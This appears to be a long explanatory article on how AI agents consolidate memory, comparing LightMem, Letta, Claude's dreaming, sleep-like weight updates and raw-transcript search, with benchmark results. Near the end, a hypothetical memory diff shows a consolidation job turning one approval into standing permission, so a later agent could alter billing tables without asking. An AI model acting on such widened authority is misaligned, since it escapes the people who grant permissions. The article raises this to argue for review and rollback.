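LightMem is a research system that Jizhan Fang and colleagues at Zhejiang University published in 2025. During a conversation, it discards words that carry little information, groups the turns by topic, and has a language model summarize each group. It then adds the summaries to long-term memory with their dates. To keep this step fast, it doesn't compare them with older entries, so contradictory entries can remain until the offline update.

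The update first builds a queue for every entry *e*ᵢ. The queue lists the other entries that might correct it:

*Q*(*e*ᵢ) = Top-*k* { (*e*ⱼ, sim(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)) : *t*ⱼ ≥ *t*ᵢ, *j* ≠ *i* }

Here *v*ᵢ is the entry's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and *t*ᵢ is its date. The function sim measures how close two embeddings are. The queue contains the *k* most similar entries that are at least as recent as *e*ᵢ. A language model reads the entry and its queue, then decides whether to update the entry, delete it or leave it alone.

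The condition on dates lets a newer entry change an older one, but never the reverse. Giving each entry its own queue also lets the system process many entries at once. A system that resolves conflicts during the conversation must finish each update before starting the next, since each may alter entries that the next one needs.

Recency is a sensible way to choose between two addresses, because people live in the last place they moved to. It works less well for exceptions. The May lamb order might be in the queue for the March note "Is vegetarian", and the model could treat the older note as obsolete because of one dinner. LightMem's update compares stored entries with one another and does not go back to the conversation, so it cannot check whether the lamb was for someone else.

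The three designs differ most in what they read and what they leave behind.

| | Letta's sleep-time agents | Claude's dreaming | LightMem's offline update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every five steps of the primary agent, by default | A developer's request, a schedule or the end of a task | An offline run at a time the developer chooses |
| Inputs | New messages and the current memory blocks | One memory store and 1 to 100 transcripts | Stored entries, each with similar entries at least as recent |
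| Edit unit | A passage or a whole memory block | A whole new store of text files | A single entry |
| Do originals survive? | Past messages stay searchable, but edits replace the text in the block | Yes, until someone deletes the old store or the transcripts | No, the update changes or deletes entries in place |
| Who approves? | Nobody by default | The developer, or software that adopts the new store unread | Nobody |

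### One memory for many agents

A manager's edits matter more when many agents read the same memory. Bilt, an American rewards company for renters, built its agents on Letta. Letta's chief executive, Charles Packer, describes in *R&D World* agents that follow customers' transactions and build profiles of them, replacing a conventional recommendation system. Bilt told *Wired* in 2025 that a single update to a memory block could change the behavior of hundreds of thousands of agents.

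Letta stores a shared block once, and every agent attached to it loads the same text into its context. When the text changes, each agent reads the new version the next time it runs. A company that changes its refund policy can correct one sentence instead of hundreds of thousands of separate notes.

A mistake spreads just as easily. Bilt was describing its control over its agents, and a company can have a person check a sentence about refunds before it goes out. A background manager may change that sentence without anyone knowing. If the manager misreads one customer's conversation, writing the error to that customer's own block misinforms one agent, while writing it to a shared block misinforms every agent that uses the block.

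Permissions can limit the damage an agent does to stored memory. Anthropic lets a developer attach up to eight memory stores to a session and make any of them read-only. In Mahes's demonstration, the agents could read the company's procedures and its list of who was responsible for what, but could write only to a separate store for current work. Anthropic also suggests one store for each user, team or project, which keeps one customer's preferences out of another's sessions. Agents can read and write to a store by default, so a developer who wants it to be read-only has to set that up.

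Sharing also makes simultaneous writes common. Claude's memory stores handle them with optimistic concurrency. When a program reads a note, it also receives a hash, a short code computed from the note's text, which it sends back with its edit. If another agent has changed the note in the meantime, the hashes no longer match and the store rejects the edit. The program then has to read the new version and try again. Agents don't have to lock files while they work, which would be slow with thousands of agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can use a store at once without overwriting each other.

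The check protects a note from an agent that hasn't read the latest version, but not from one that has read it and rewrites it badly. 机器之心 describes a simulated company acquisition in which several agents built linked pages from a set of contracts and wrote to one shared table of terms. They overwrote one another's work and left terms out, and the legal briefs based on those pages covered only 41 of the 57 facts that the graders looked for. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions so that each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. Letta also gives the blocks a single writer by default, but it doesn't require that writer to quote anything.

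### Is a second agent necessary?

A skeptic could accept nearly all of this and still doubt that memory needs a separate manager. The working agent could do the same job after finishing its task, when nobody is waiting, if it had access to the other transcripts. Dreaming itself can run at that point. On this view, the benefit comes from having extra time and access to those transcripts, and a second agent is mainly a convenient way to provide both.

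The objection gets stronger as models improve, because better notes leave a manager less to repair. Claude Opus 5.5 finished *Pokémon Red* with a small set of notes that it revised as it played. Claude Sonnet 5 read its memory before answering, unprompted, in nine out of ten cases, while the older Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. But even agents this careful would have missed the 60-second pattern.

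A separate manager still has practical advantages. It can have different permissions from the agents it serves, so a company can let a thousand agents read a memory block but only one process edit it. It can also run on a different model. If the manager starts making bad edits, the developer can turn it off while the working agents keep using the notes they already have.

Results from two customers don't settle the case for a separate memory manager, because neither compares one with an agent that had the same transcripts and the same amount of time to organize its own memory. Anthropic's announcement of dreaming credits it with a roughly sixfold rise in completion rates in tests at Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. It gives no starting rate or number of tasks, so a rise from 2% to 12% would fit as well as one from 15% to 90%. An earlier announcement quotes the online retailer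 Rakuten as having 97% fewer first-pass errors, though Mahes's talk puts the figure at 90%. Rakuten was using ordinary memory stores, and dreaming had not yet launched. Both results are testimonials from companies that a vendor chose to feature.

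## The case for sleep-like consolidation into model weights

Even an agent with excellent notes has to load or search them in every session, because its model stays the same. Some researchers instead want to update the model's weights with recent experience during idle periods, much as many neuroscientists think the sleeping brain moves memories into long-term storage.

### A fast memory and a slow one

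The theory behind these designs grew out of a puzzle about amnesia. In the 1950s, a surgeon removed large parts of a patient's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, along with some nearby tissue. Afterward the patient, known as HM, could barely form new memories. He had also lost much of his memory of the weeks and months before the operation, yet his older memories seemed intact.

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reviewed animal experiments with the same pattern. Rats that lost the hippocampus within 24 hours of an experience remembered it no better than chance, while rats that lost it later remembered much more. Something about the older memories must have changed while the hippocampus was still there, because ordinary fading would have left them weaker than the newer ones. In some human patients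 the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more, so the change can be very slow.

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus records the details of an experience immediately. Later it reactivates the record many times, and each time the connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, change a little. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. This account became known as complementary learning systems theory.

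Slow learning in the neocortex helps protect existing knowledge. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal should avoid the place after that one encounter. But if its neocortex made large changes to learn about one lion, it could damage what the animal knew about less dangerous species, because the same connections hold that knowledge too. Artificial neural networks have this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *A complementary systems account of word learning* describes the remedy, which is to teach the new material slowly and interleave it with examples of the old.

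Small steps also protect against unusual events. Suppose a system estimates how often someone eats meat, and updates its estimate *w* after every meal:

*w* ← *w* + *η*(*x* − *w*)

Here *x* is 1 for a meal with meat and 0 for one without, and *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is 0.01, one lamb dinner moves the estimate for a lifelong vegetarian from 0 to 1%. If *η* is 1, the same dinner moves it to 100%, and the earlier meals no longer affect the estimate. A slow learner therefore picks up general patterns but retains little of any single event, which is why the theory also includes the hippocampus.

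Most of the direct evidence for replay comes from rodents. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. When a rat rests or sleeps, cells that fired in sequence along a path do so again about 20 times faster, so the brain can replay one event many times in a single sleep. These bursts coincide with brief electrical ripples that spread to the neocortex. Kumaran and colleagues also cite experiments in which rats consolidated their memories significantly less well when researchers disrupted the ripples. This is stronger evidence than the recordings, because the replay they show could have been a by-product of the day's activity with no effect on memory. In people, Lee and colleagues cite a study by Momennejad and colleagues in which signs of replay during rest predicted better planning afterward.

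### Replay in machine learning

Machine learning had a version of replay before the 1995 theory. In 1992, Long-Ji Lin described experience replay, in which an agent that learns by trial and error stores what it did and what happened, then trains on those records repeatedly. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described a network that used experience replay and learned to play Atari video games at a human level. Kumaran, who worked at DeepMind, says in *R&D World* that the 1995 theory inspired parts of that network. Its store of recent play resembled the hippocampus, and replaying episodes in mixed order kept a single run of the game from dominating what the network learned.

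Experience replay needs the old data, which takes up space and may be private or no longer available. Generative replay avoids this by training a model on new data mixed with generated examples that resemble what it learned before. Kumaran and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the brain, where new experiences might alternate with patterns that the neocortex produces from its existing knowledge. However, a model with a faulty memory may produce faulty examples and train on them.

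A third line of work uses no examples. González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020), in *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, note that early fixes, such as reducing the overlap between a network's internal representations, helped only in specific cases. In 2022, Tadros and colleagues, from the same research group, tried a sleep-like phase. After a network had learned a new task, they fed it noise and let a simple local rule adjust its connections according to which units were active together. The network could then perform old tasks that it had appeared to forget, so the old knowledge must have survived in the weights even though the network could no longer use it. However, these networks were image classifiers, much smaller than a language model.

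### Extra passes before the cache is cleared

Lee and colleagues apply the idea to the moment when a language model runs out of context. A transformer, the standard design for a language model, keeps intermediate results for every token it has read in an attention cache. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the total computation grows with the square of the length. Some newer models save memory by combining attention with fast weights, a grid of numbers that stays the same size however much the model reads. Ordinary weights don't change while a model is in use, but fast weights change with every token. In a simple version, the update is:

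**S**ₜ = *α*ₜ**S**ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ**v**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ

The vector **k**ₜ works like an address, and **v**ₜ is the content the model stores there. The number *α*ₜ sets how much of the old content remains, and *β*ₜ sets how strongly the model writes the new content. The model reads from the grid **S**ₜ by multiplying it by a query vector **q**ₜ.

Lee's team add a "sleep" whenever the context window fills up:

1. The model stops taking in new text.
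2. It passes over the text in its window *N* times and updates the fast weights on each pass.
3. It clears the attention cache and reads on.
4. When it has to answer, it does so in one ordinary pass, using the fast weights and whatever text is still in the window.

The researchers train the ordinary weights through this whole procedure, so the model learns to produce fast weights that lead to right answers. With *N* = 1, the procedure is the same as that of an existing hybrid model, which serves as the baseline.

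The repeated passes give the model time to work something out from the text before losing access to it. Lee's team tested this with Rule 110, a rule that repeatedly rewrites a string of ones and zeros and has no known efficient shortcut for finding the result after many steps. The model read four unrelated strings of 24 digits, with its cache cleared after each, and then had to give the first digit that each string would have after 32 steps. A plain transformer could only guess, since the strings were gone. After training on nearly five billion tokens, the baseline reached about 10% accuracy, compared with about 20% for two passes and more than 30% for three or four. The baseline had no trouble recalling the original first digits of strings of the same length, so it lacked computation rather than space.

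In the second test, the model read a shuffled list of links that formed a loop of up to 75 points. It then had to say which point came *k* steps after a given one. The baseline made little progress when *k* was four or more, and the two-pass model stalled when *k* was eight or more. Only the four-pass model began to improve at 16. This test resembles an agent's use of memory more closely than Rule 110 does, because the model had to organize the loop before it knew where a question would start or how many steps it would take.

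The team also fine-tuned two pretrained models on GSM-Infinite, a set of generated arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. Each problem was 2,000 to 3,300 tokens long, and the window held 2,000 tokens. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Passes | Six-operation problems | Eight-operation problems |
|---|---|---|---|
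| Jet-Nemotron 2B | 1 | 74.2 | 35.1 |
| Jet-Nemotron 2B | 6 | 81.2 | 38.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1 | 41.9 | 21.0 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | 61.5 | 27.2 |

The gains are real, but the researchers put each question before its problem, so the models could select relevant facts as they read. An assistant that consolidates overnight must do so before it receives the questions. In a variant with a sliding window of only 512 tokens, extra passes raised Ouro's accuracy on easy two-operation problems from 59.6% to 90.5%. Those problems need little reasoning, so the extra passes must also have helped the model keep the right facts.

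The method's drawbacks are mainly in training, which slows roughly in proportion to *N* and can become unstable. Despite its name, the method is closer in two respects to compaction than to the jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic call dreaming. During training, the fast weights start at zero for each new problem, and no test carries them from one session to another. The sleep also begins when the window is full, whether or not a user is waiting.

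### Google's sleep framework

Lee's team first called their paper *Language Models Need Sleep*, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists it under that title. They renamed it when they learned that Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), from Google Research and Cornell University, had already used the title for a different method. Behrouz's group wants a model to keep learning after its release, for as long as it is in use.

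An early version of the paper had been public since September 2025, and Google Research announced this method to a wider audience on October 27, 2026, in *The sleep framework*. Two of the paper's authors, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, wrote the announcement, and *告别知识截止日* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites the paper as its source. The "sleep framework" is therefore the paper's method under a shorter name.

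Behrouz and colleagues liken how language models forget each session to HM's amnesia. Their remedy builds on a design that *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented as a way to reduce catastrophic forgetting. Part of the network becomes a chain of blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The fast blocks store new material quickly but soon overwrite it, while the slow ones change rarely and retain what they have stored.

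While awake, the model takes in text. It goes to sleep when a fast block is due for an update, since the update would erase some of what the block holds. The first phase of sleep, memory consolidation, moves that knowledge into the next slower block:

1. The system calculates the fast block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It unlocks a small set of unused parameters in the slower block.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the update and the newly unlocked parameters.
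4. It trains only the new parameters, until the student behaves like the teacher.
5. It applies the update and resets the extra parameters that the fast block had gained in earlier sleeps, so the block can use them again.

The teacher still has the knowledge that the update will erase, so the new parameters have to take it over for the student to match. Training maximizes this score, averaged over texts *y* that the student writes:

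(1 − *α*) · *r*(*y*) − *α* · *D*(teacher ‖ student)

Here *D* measures how far the two models' predictions differ, token by token. The reward *r* is higher when the student continues a passage as the teacher did. One part depends on whether a separate model judges that the two continuations mean the same thing, and the other on how many edits would turn one into the other. The number *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Because the teacher writes the practice texts, the model needs no stored transcripts, and the method is a form of generative replay.

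The second phase is also called dreaming, but it has little in common with Anthropic's or OpenAI's product. The model writes synthetic training texts about recent material. At each step, the system also activates a randomly chosen part of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the texts that would change the model most, plus a few random ones, and trains a temporary copy of the model on each. If the copy does better on a test, the system rewards the model for writing that text, so the model gradually learns to write more useful texts. Much of this comes from SEAL, an earlier method in which a model generates its own training data.

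The test makes the method hard to use for an assistant's memory, because a user's conversations, unlike a benchmark, don't come with questions and answers. The system would have to write them from the transcript, and if it misread the conversation, the same error could end up in both the training data and the test.

The experiment closest to agent memory used passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The models trained on the passages and then answered questions about them without access to the text. In one version they trained on a single passage, and in the other they trained on 200 passages in one run and answered all 974 questions about them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

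| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing, and most of the best version's improvement over it came from dreaming. Even so, the best version got more than half the questions wrong, and the untrained model would have got about two-thirds as many right as it did. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a model that looks up the passage and reads it, so for remembering particular facts, the table is better evidence against fine-tuning than against notes.

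The evidence on skills is better. Behrouz's team had models study two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained. One with three consolidation stages scored nearly as well as it did when it studied each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning led to catastrophic forgetting in at least one of the languages. Two languages are a small test of continual learning, but the theory is about learning new things without forgetting old ones, and the method largely solved that problem here.

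Other results vary in how much they say about memory:

- **Long texts.** On BABILong, which hides facts in very long documents, the sleep model stayed almost perfect up to 10 million tokens. Two other small models with special memory designs kept up until about one million. All three had trained on the task, and without that training their scores dropped substantially.
- **Mathematics.** The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 AIME contest, against 76.6% for the best rival method. On the 2025 contest, it rose by less than a point.
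- **Visual puzzles.** The success rate on ARC, which tests abstract reasoning from a few examples, was 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. There were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had left out those that the standard setup could not solve.

Each training step with this method takes about four times as much computation as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, but Behrouz's team report that fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. That makes the method efficient for teaching a skill to one model. It doesn't show that running the method every night for each of a million users would be practical, and the paper doesn't estimate how much computation that would take.

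### Knowledge that needs no retrieval

The best argument for putting memory into weights is that the model never has to search for it. A note about a nut allergy is useless if the assistant plans a birthday cake without searching its notes. A memory block in the context avoids the search but has limited space. Knowledge in the weights takes up no context and is available whatever the subject. It can also include things that are hard to write down, such as a feel for how sentences work in Manchu.

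Training a fact into a model's weights does not guarantee that the model can recall it, as the SQuAD results show. An agent searching its notes can also miss a fact, but if it finds the right note, it can read the exact text. With weights, there is no sign of which facts the model failed to absorb.

This kind of memory is also difficult to inspect. In *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a commentary for people who work on search rankings, Forrester (2026) warns that the framework would turn a model's knowledge cutoff into "a schedule you cannot see". Today a company can state a single cutoff date for its model. With regular sleep, what the model knows would depend on when it last consolidated and what it took in before that.

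Correcting a memory is harder still. Suppose an assistant has wrongly learned that a user eats meat. In Google's framework, the parameters unlocked during one sleep hold everything the fast block passed on, so removing them would remove much else. After a later sleep, some of that knowledge may have moved to a slower block. Lee's fast weights add all their contents together in one grid, which an operator can wipe but not edit one memory at a time. In either system, the operator could restore a copy saved before the mistake, but would lose everything learned since. Further training might teach the model the right answer, but nobody could confirm by reading the weights that the wrong one was gone. No benchmark in either paper tests whether a model can forget something on request.

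Consolidating many customers' conversations into one model also creates a privacy problem, because a detail from one customer could surface in another's session. Separate parameters for each customer would prevent this, and Google's additions are small enough to make that conceivable, but a company would have to store, load and update every set.

### How far the sleep analogy goes

The biology has also influenced systems that never change the weights. Anthropic introduces its work on agent memory with the hippocampus and links to the 1995 paper. In 机器之心's account, an agent's transcripts correspond to the fast hippocampal record, and dreaming corresponds to the offline review that turns some of it into lasting knowledge. Chemical signals in the brain mark certain experiences as important, so the brain replays them more often, and Claude can similarly tag notable events in a transcript for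 later. Anthropic nonetheless leaves weight changes out of its definition of agent memory. *Auto-Dreamer* also consolidates text and draws on complementary learning systems theory.

These borrowings are sensible, because keeping a quick, detailed record apart from a slower, more general one is good design whether or not the brain does it. But a text-based job resembles sleep mostly in its schedule. In the theory, the neocortex changes slightly with each of many replays, and older memories are replayed in between. A consolidation job typically reads its material and replaces a note in one step. When LightMem overwrites an old entry with a new one, this amounts to a learning rate of *η* = 1. Claude's dreaming does some mixing by considering many transcripts together, but it replays an older session only if the developer includes it.

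Text also lacks the problem that interleaving solves, which is that learning a new association in a neural network can disturb every other one. Adding a line about invoices to a folder of notes leaves the line about diet unchanged, so the brain's reason for consolidating slowly and offline doesn't justify rewriting the notes. The case for rewriting them has to rest on practical advantages, such as seeing many sessions at once.

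Designs that change weights are closer to the theory, but they also depart from it. Lee's model replays the same passage several times without interleaving older material. Google's framework protects old knowledge mainly by freezing the parameters that hold it and unlocking new ones. The brain has no known way to lock a set of connections permanently, and a model that does so needs spare parameters. The slowest block has no slower one to pass its contents to, so its spare parameters should eventually run out.

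A perfect copy of human consolidation would also be unreliable for keeping records. Kumaran and colleagues report that replay favors places where an animal found a reward, and that it can join pieces of separate journeys into a route the animal never took. They think this is useful because it lets rare but important events have more influence than their frequency would give them. An invented route may well help an animal find food, but it doesn't help a user when an assistant joins two conversations into an agreement that nobody made. Models of memory also need to prevent what *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* calls "runaway consolidation", in which the strongest memories keep getting stronger at the expense of the rest. An agent that treats frequently recalled notes as more important could develop the same problem.

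Neuroscientists also disagree about what consolidation does. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes multiple trace theory, in which the hippocampus stores a memory again each time a person recalls it. Some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life. This theory would give engineers a biological argument for keeping every transcript permanently.

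## The case for keeping the raw record and reviewing every rewrite

Engineers also have a reason, unrelated to the brain, to keep every transcript. Whoever summarizes a conversation has to decide what to leave out before knowing what anyone will ask about it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who tells an assistant to use type hints "everywhere". A summary records that the user prefers type hints but omits the word "everywhere". In a test on constructed conversations, a model working from summaries gave the exact answer to questions about such instructions 14% of the time, compared with 91% when it had the original wording.

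Some researchers conclude that transcripts should remain the authoritative record and that agents should search them when a question comes up. Others accept a rewritten store if someone can check and undo each change.

### Searching when the question arrives

*General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research* (2025) takes the strictest position, arguing that memory can be lossless only if an agent searches its complete history. Its system saves every session in full, along with a short note about it. When a request comes in, a "researcher" uses the notes to plan a search, reads the results, and searches again until it has enough information. Work done in advance only makes the search easier.

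*Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) also favors waiting until a request arrives, so that the system can use it to choose what to include.

The basic technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a program finds relevant passages and puts them in the model's context. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, built a plain version for conversation histories:

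1. It cuts the transcripts into overlapping pieces of 256 tokens, with their dates, and computes an embedding for each piece.
2. When a question arrives, it finds the 128 pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
3. A second model reads each of those pieces alongside the question and picks the best 15.
4. The answering model reads the 15 pieces and works out which facts are still current.

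With a raw record, no language model rewrites anything before a question arrives. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) goes further and lets the agent run repeated keyword searches over unmodified chat logs, much as a person would look for an old message.

### Raw history against processed memory

An's comparison is the cleanest because only the stored text differed, while the search method and the answering model stayed the same. One version stored verbatim pieces of the conversation, and the other stored facts, decisions and events that a language model had extracted.

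Other teams tested whole systems. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared raw-history search with six published memory systems, including LightMem. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems with three answering models, and Bao's team tested twelve. Most of these teams used LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions. Each question in the smaller version, LongMemEval-S, comes with a history of about 115,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

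| Comparison | Test | Raw-history search | Best processed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| An | LongMemEval-S | 67.4 | 45.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | LongMemEval-S | 78.0 | 64.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | BEAM-100K, 20 long conversations | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| He and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Luna | LongMemEval-S, a fifth of the questions | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| He and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Luna | MINT-Eval, many interfering facts | 34.5 | 38.4 |
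| Bao and colleagues | LongMemEval | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Bao and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MemoryAgentBench, 14 sources | 53.4 | 47.9 |
| *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* | Average of six benchmarks | 58.2 | 53.2 |

Raw history usually outscores rewritten memory, by margins ranging from 0.1 to 22 points. Search quality explains some of that range. When Zhou's team switched to a better embedding model, one version of raw-history search rose from 63.2% to 78.0%. With the weaker model, it would have scored slightly below LightMem.

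Several results suggest that the writing step causes the loss. As An randomly deleted more of the stored text, up to four-fifths, accuracy on another set of conversations, LoCoMo, fell steadily from 43.9% to 9.0%. In *Reproducing LightMem* (2026), Zhou's group gave a model exactly the right evidence, so the search could not fail. The model answered 89.0% of questions correctly from the original messages and 77.7% from LightMem's notes on them. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that two other systems, Mem0 and MemU, stored fewer and less informative notes as sessions got longer.

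In Zhou's tests on LongMemEval-S, raw history scored 88.9% on questions about changed facts and processed memory scored 79.2%, though processing ought to help most with keeping facts up to date. Bao's team examined 33,902 decisions that Mem0 made about what to write. Only 1.9% changed or removed existing text, and accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 67.4% to 69.4% when the team turned off updates and deletions.

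Searching the raw history works badly when a change to one fact affects another. Suppose a user says that the team will meet in York if the Leeds office closes, and months later mentions that the office has closed. A search for where the team meets may find the rule and miss the closure. On questions of this type, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 82% right when Bao's team gave it all the evidence, but only 4% when it relied on raw-history search. The seven other memory systems processed the history, but they all scored below 10%.

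If the history fits in the model's context, the model can read all of it instead of searching. DeepSeek got 48% of the same questions right this way, and GPT-5.6 Luna's best score on MINT-Eval, 39.7%, also came from reading everything. An older, smaller Qwen model in Zhou's study scored only 22% on LongMemEval-S with the full history, so this approach has become realistic only with better models. A company's logs from thousands of sessions still won't fit in the context.

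Processed memory had some consistent advantages. LightMem's notes beat raw messages by an average of 5.5 points when the answering model could read very little text. Systems with processed memory were also better at declining to answer. On BEAM's unanswerable questions, the best memory system scored 76.2% and the best raw search 61.2%. A search of a full transcript nearly always turns up something that looks relevant, and the model then uses it.

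These studies are only indirect evidence about dreaming. Most of the systems extract notes as conversations come in, and none of the four teams tested OpenAI's or Anthropic's background jobs. The questions also tend to be about details from the conversations, which favors the raw record. He et al. found that simple keyword matching could score above 50% on some memory benchmarks. When they had agents learn from past tasks, short workflows distilled from earlier attempts could beat the raw logs on web tasks, but several such methods did worse than the logs on tool use.

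### Notes that lead back to the source

An agent can keep both notes and transcripts. In one experiment, storing extracted notes alongside the verbatim text did not significantly reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell when the notes replaced the text.

He et al. tried the same remedy on existing systems by searching the original history as well as the notes, then ranking the results together. On LongMemEval-S, SimpleMem rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above raw search at 81.4%. On a test of users' preferences, all three modified systems overtook raw search. This is the best result here for processed memory, and it depends on keeping the raw record, though some of the gain may come from searching in two places.

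*MemFit* (2026) keeps each piece of conversation verbatim, in a store with no operation for merging, rewriting or deleting. A language model writes two-sentence summaries of longer stretches, and each summary lists the pieces it covers. The agent uses the summaries to find the right stretch, then answers from the original words. When a user corrects a fact, the store keeps both the old statement and the correction, each with its date.

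*MemMachine* (2026) was the only system to beat Bao's raw search overall in any of seven combinations of benchmark and model. It too stores raw conversation, and uses a language model mainly for summaries and user profiles.

### What a reviewable rewrite needs

Keeping the transcripts also makes rewriting less dangerous. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) calls a scheme reversible if the raw record stays archived and searchable, and irreversible if a lossy summary overwrites it. Claude's dreaming is reversible by this definition as long as the developer keeps the transcripts and the old store.

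A separate output store protects the old notes, but it doesn't tell a reviewer what is different about the new ones. For that, a reviewer needs a list of changes. Du reports that some teams get more use out of a "memory diff", which shows what changed in the store between two turns of a conversation, than out of ordinary logs. After a night's consolidation, a coding agent's list might look like this:

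| Edit | Old notes | New note | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Merge | "Run tests with make test." "Use make test, not pytest." | "Run tests with make test, not pytest." | Sessions of November 3 and 9 |
| 2. Update | "The staging server is alder." | "The staging server is birch, since November 12." | Session of November 12 |
| 3. Merge | "Ask Priya before changing the billing tables." "Priya approved the billing change on November 17." | "Priya has approved changes to the billing tables." | Sessions of November 5 and 17 |
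| 4. Delete | "The login fix is waiting for review." | None | Session of November 18, which records the merge |

A reviewer should reject the third edit because it turns Priya's approval of one change into standing permission. The next agent might then alter the billing tables without asking. The right edit would keep the rule and drop the approval, which is no longer needed.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "authority" for whatever permits a stored item to influence an action. Edit 3 is far more serious than a wrong server name because it changes who may do what.

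If the bad note gets through, version history lets someone repair it. Anthropic's log shows which agent and session a memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version or redact content from the history. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* documents the commands for listing, retrieving and redacting versions. But rolling back the note won't restore the billing tables. It also won't fix other notes that a later job derived from this one, unless the system recorded the connection. Ding and colleagues therefore count a memory as recoverable only to the extent that someone can also roll back what the system derived from it and the decisions it affected.

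A probation buffer would catch some errors before they do harm. Du proposes that new memories wait in a "hot" buffer and enter long-term storage only after the system has verified them again, removed duplicates and scored their importance. In the example, rechecking the November 17 transcript would show approval for a single change. Du also suggests requiring an agent to cite specific episodes for each general conclusion, so that the checker can look them up.

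Du says a designer adopting the proposal would have to decide how long probation lasts, what counts as passing, and what happens if the buffer fills up first. The designer must also decide whether agents can use a memory while it waits. If they can, the buffer offers little protection, but if they can't, an agent may spend the day looking for a server whose new location, recorded last night, is still in the buffer. Allowing agents to read new facts but not new permissions would be a reasonable compromise.

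### The literature on recovery

Ding and colleagues looked at how much attention researchers give to this kind of control. In June 2026, they published a survey of 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. They labeled each work with the stages of memory it mainly deals with, so that one work could have several labels. Here are five of the ten stages:

| Stage | Works |
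|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Auditing | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. Developers can buy or build version history today, but they have almost no published evidence on how well agents recover with it.

The researchers caution that these counts describe only their own collection, not the whole field. Their method should have inflated the number of works on recovery, because they aimed most of their later searches at rollback, deletion and permissions. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though rollback alone stayed below 10%.

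### What a full record costs

One objection to keeping everything is that logs grow without limit. Du recommends keeping raw records as a supplement to summaries, but calls storing every interaction verbatim "almost always wrong", because greetings and repeated confirmations get in the way of the search. The benchmark results suggest that good search still works with a fair amount of this clutter. With GPT-5 mini, the agent in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* scored 93.2% on LongMemEval-S and 89.3% on the version with much longer histories, a difference within the margin of error.

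A growing record is a problem for processed memory too. Bao's team fed a single conversation of nearly a million tokens into several systems. Indexing the raw text took 20 minutes. Among the other systems that finished, the fastest took more than three hours and the slowest took 27 hours.

Searching raw text costs more per question than using extracted notes. In An's main test, it cost 65% more because the model had more to read. But it also gave more correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $12.50 for raw text and $11.90 for notes. The user also has to wait while the agent searches.

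Transcripts also preserve mistakes. If a user gives the wrong date and corrects it a week later, both statements stay in the record, and a search may return only the wrong one. A consolidation job can resolve the conflict once, so the agent doesn't have to resolve it every time it searches. Permanent storage is also a problem when a user wants something erased, and Bao and colleagues list privacy and deletion among their method's unsolved problems.

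Search is also limited because somebody has to think of the question, and better technology won't change that. No agent in Anthropic's demonstration had reason to search for the 60-second pattern that the dreaming job found. This is a good reason to run such jobs, but not to let them replace the records they read.

### Will anyone read the changes?

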